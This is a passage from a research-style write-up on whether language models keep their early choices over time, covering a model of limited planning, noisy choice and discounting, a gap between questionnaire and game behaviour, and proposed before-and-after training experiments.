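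The deadline test described above measures a more basic ability, ruling out options that can't pay out in time. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, did this 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

A model may also abandon a plan because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences, discounting and limited planning together. In their model, the probability of an action is

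(1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · P_full + ω · P_one] + ε/N.

Here ω is the chance that the decision-maker looks only one step ahead, ε is the chance that it picks at random, and N is the number of actions. P_full and P_one are the action's probabilities under full and one-step planning. Full planning includes an exponential discount, and both kinds allow for noise and a tendency to repeat the previous action.

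This shows how behaviour can look inconsistent even when preferences are fixed. Suppose ω is 0.2 and one-step planning always favours a different action from full planning. Even without noise, the decision-maker follows the full plan for five rounds in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Abels and colleagues fitted the joint model to the choices of three language models with 27 to 31 billion parameters in one- to five-round games about contributing to a group or sharing a resource. It predicted new choices better than a model that fitted preferences but assumed full planning and almost no noise. However, they acknowledge that the data don't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. For example, a discount factor of zero produces the same choices as always looking one step ahead.

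They also found that the language models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in one-off questions, but almost none in the games. The gap remained in the final round, where no planning is needed, so limited planning can't be the whole explanation. A tester who asks a model about a choice in a questionnaire and then observes that choice in a game may therefore mistake an effect of the format for a reversal.

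### Before and after outcome-based training

All three studies compare finished models, so they can't show how outcome-based training affects consistency. Measuring that effect would require testing the same model before and after the training, with the same binding choices at the start and at the later step. A third copy, given the same amount of training on similar text but no outcome reward, would show how much of any change came from further training in general.

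This test measures how much the gap between early and late choices changes with training, so it needs more samples than the basic test. Suppose the untrained model picks the thorough repair 90% of the time at the start and 80% at step 30, while the trained model picks it 90% of the time at both points. Detecting this difference takes about 340 independent samples in each of the four conditions.

A further test would show whether a flaw in the objective affects the model's behaviour. It would involve training two more copies, one with a consistent objective and one with a known inconsistency, such as GiGPO's mixture of discounted and undiscounted returns. If both copies keep their early choices equally often, the flaw had little effect at the strength tested. If only the second copy reverses its choices, and does so at the delays where its objective implies a switch, the objective is the likely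 cause.
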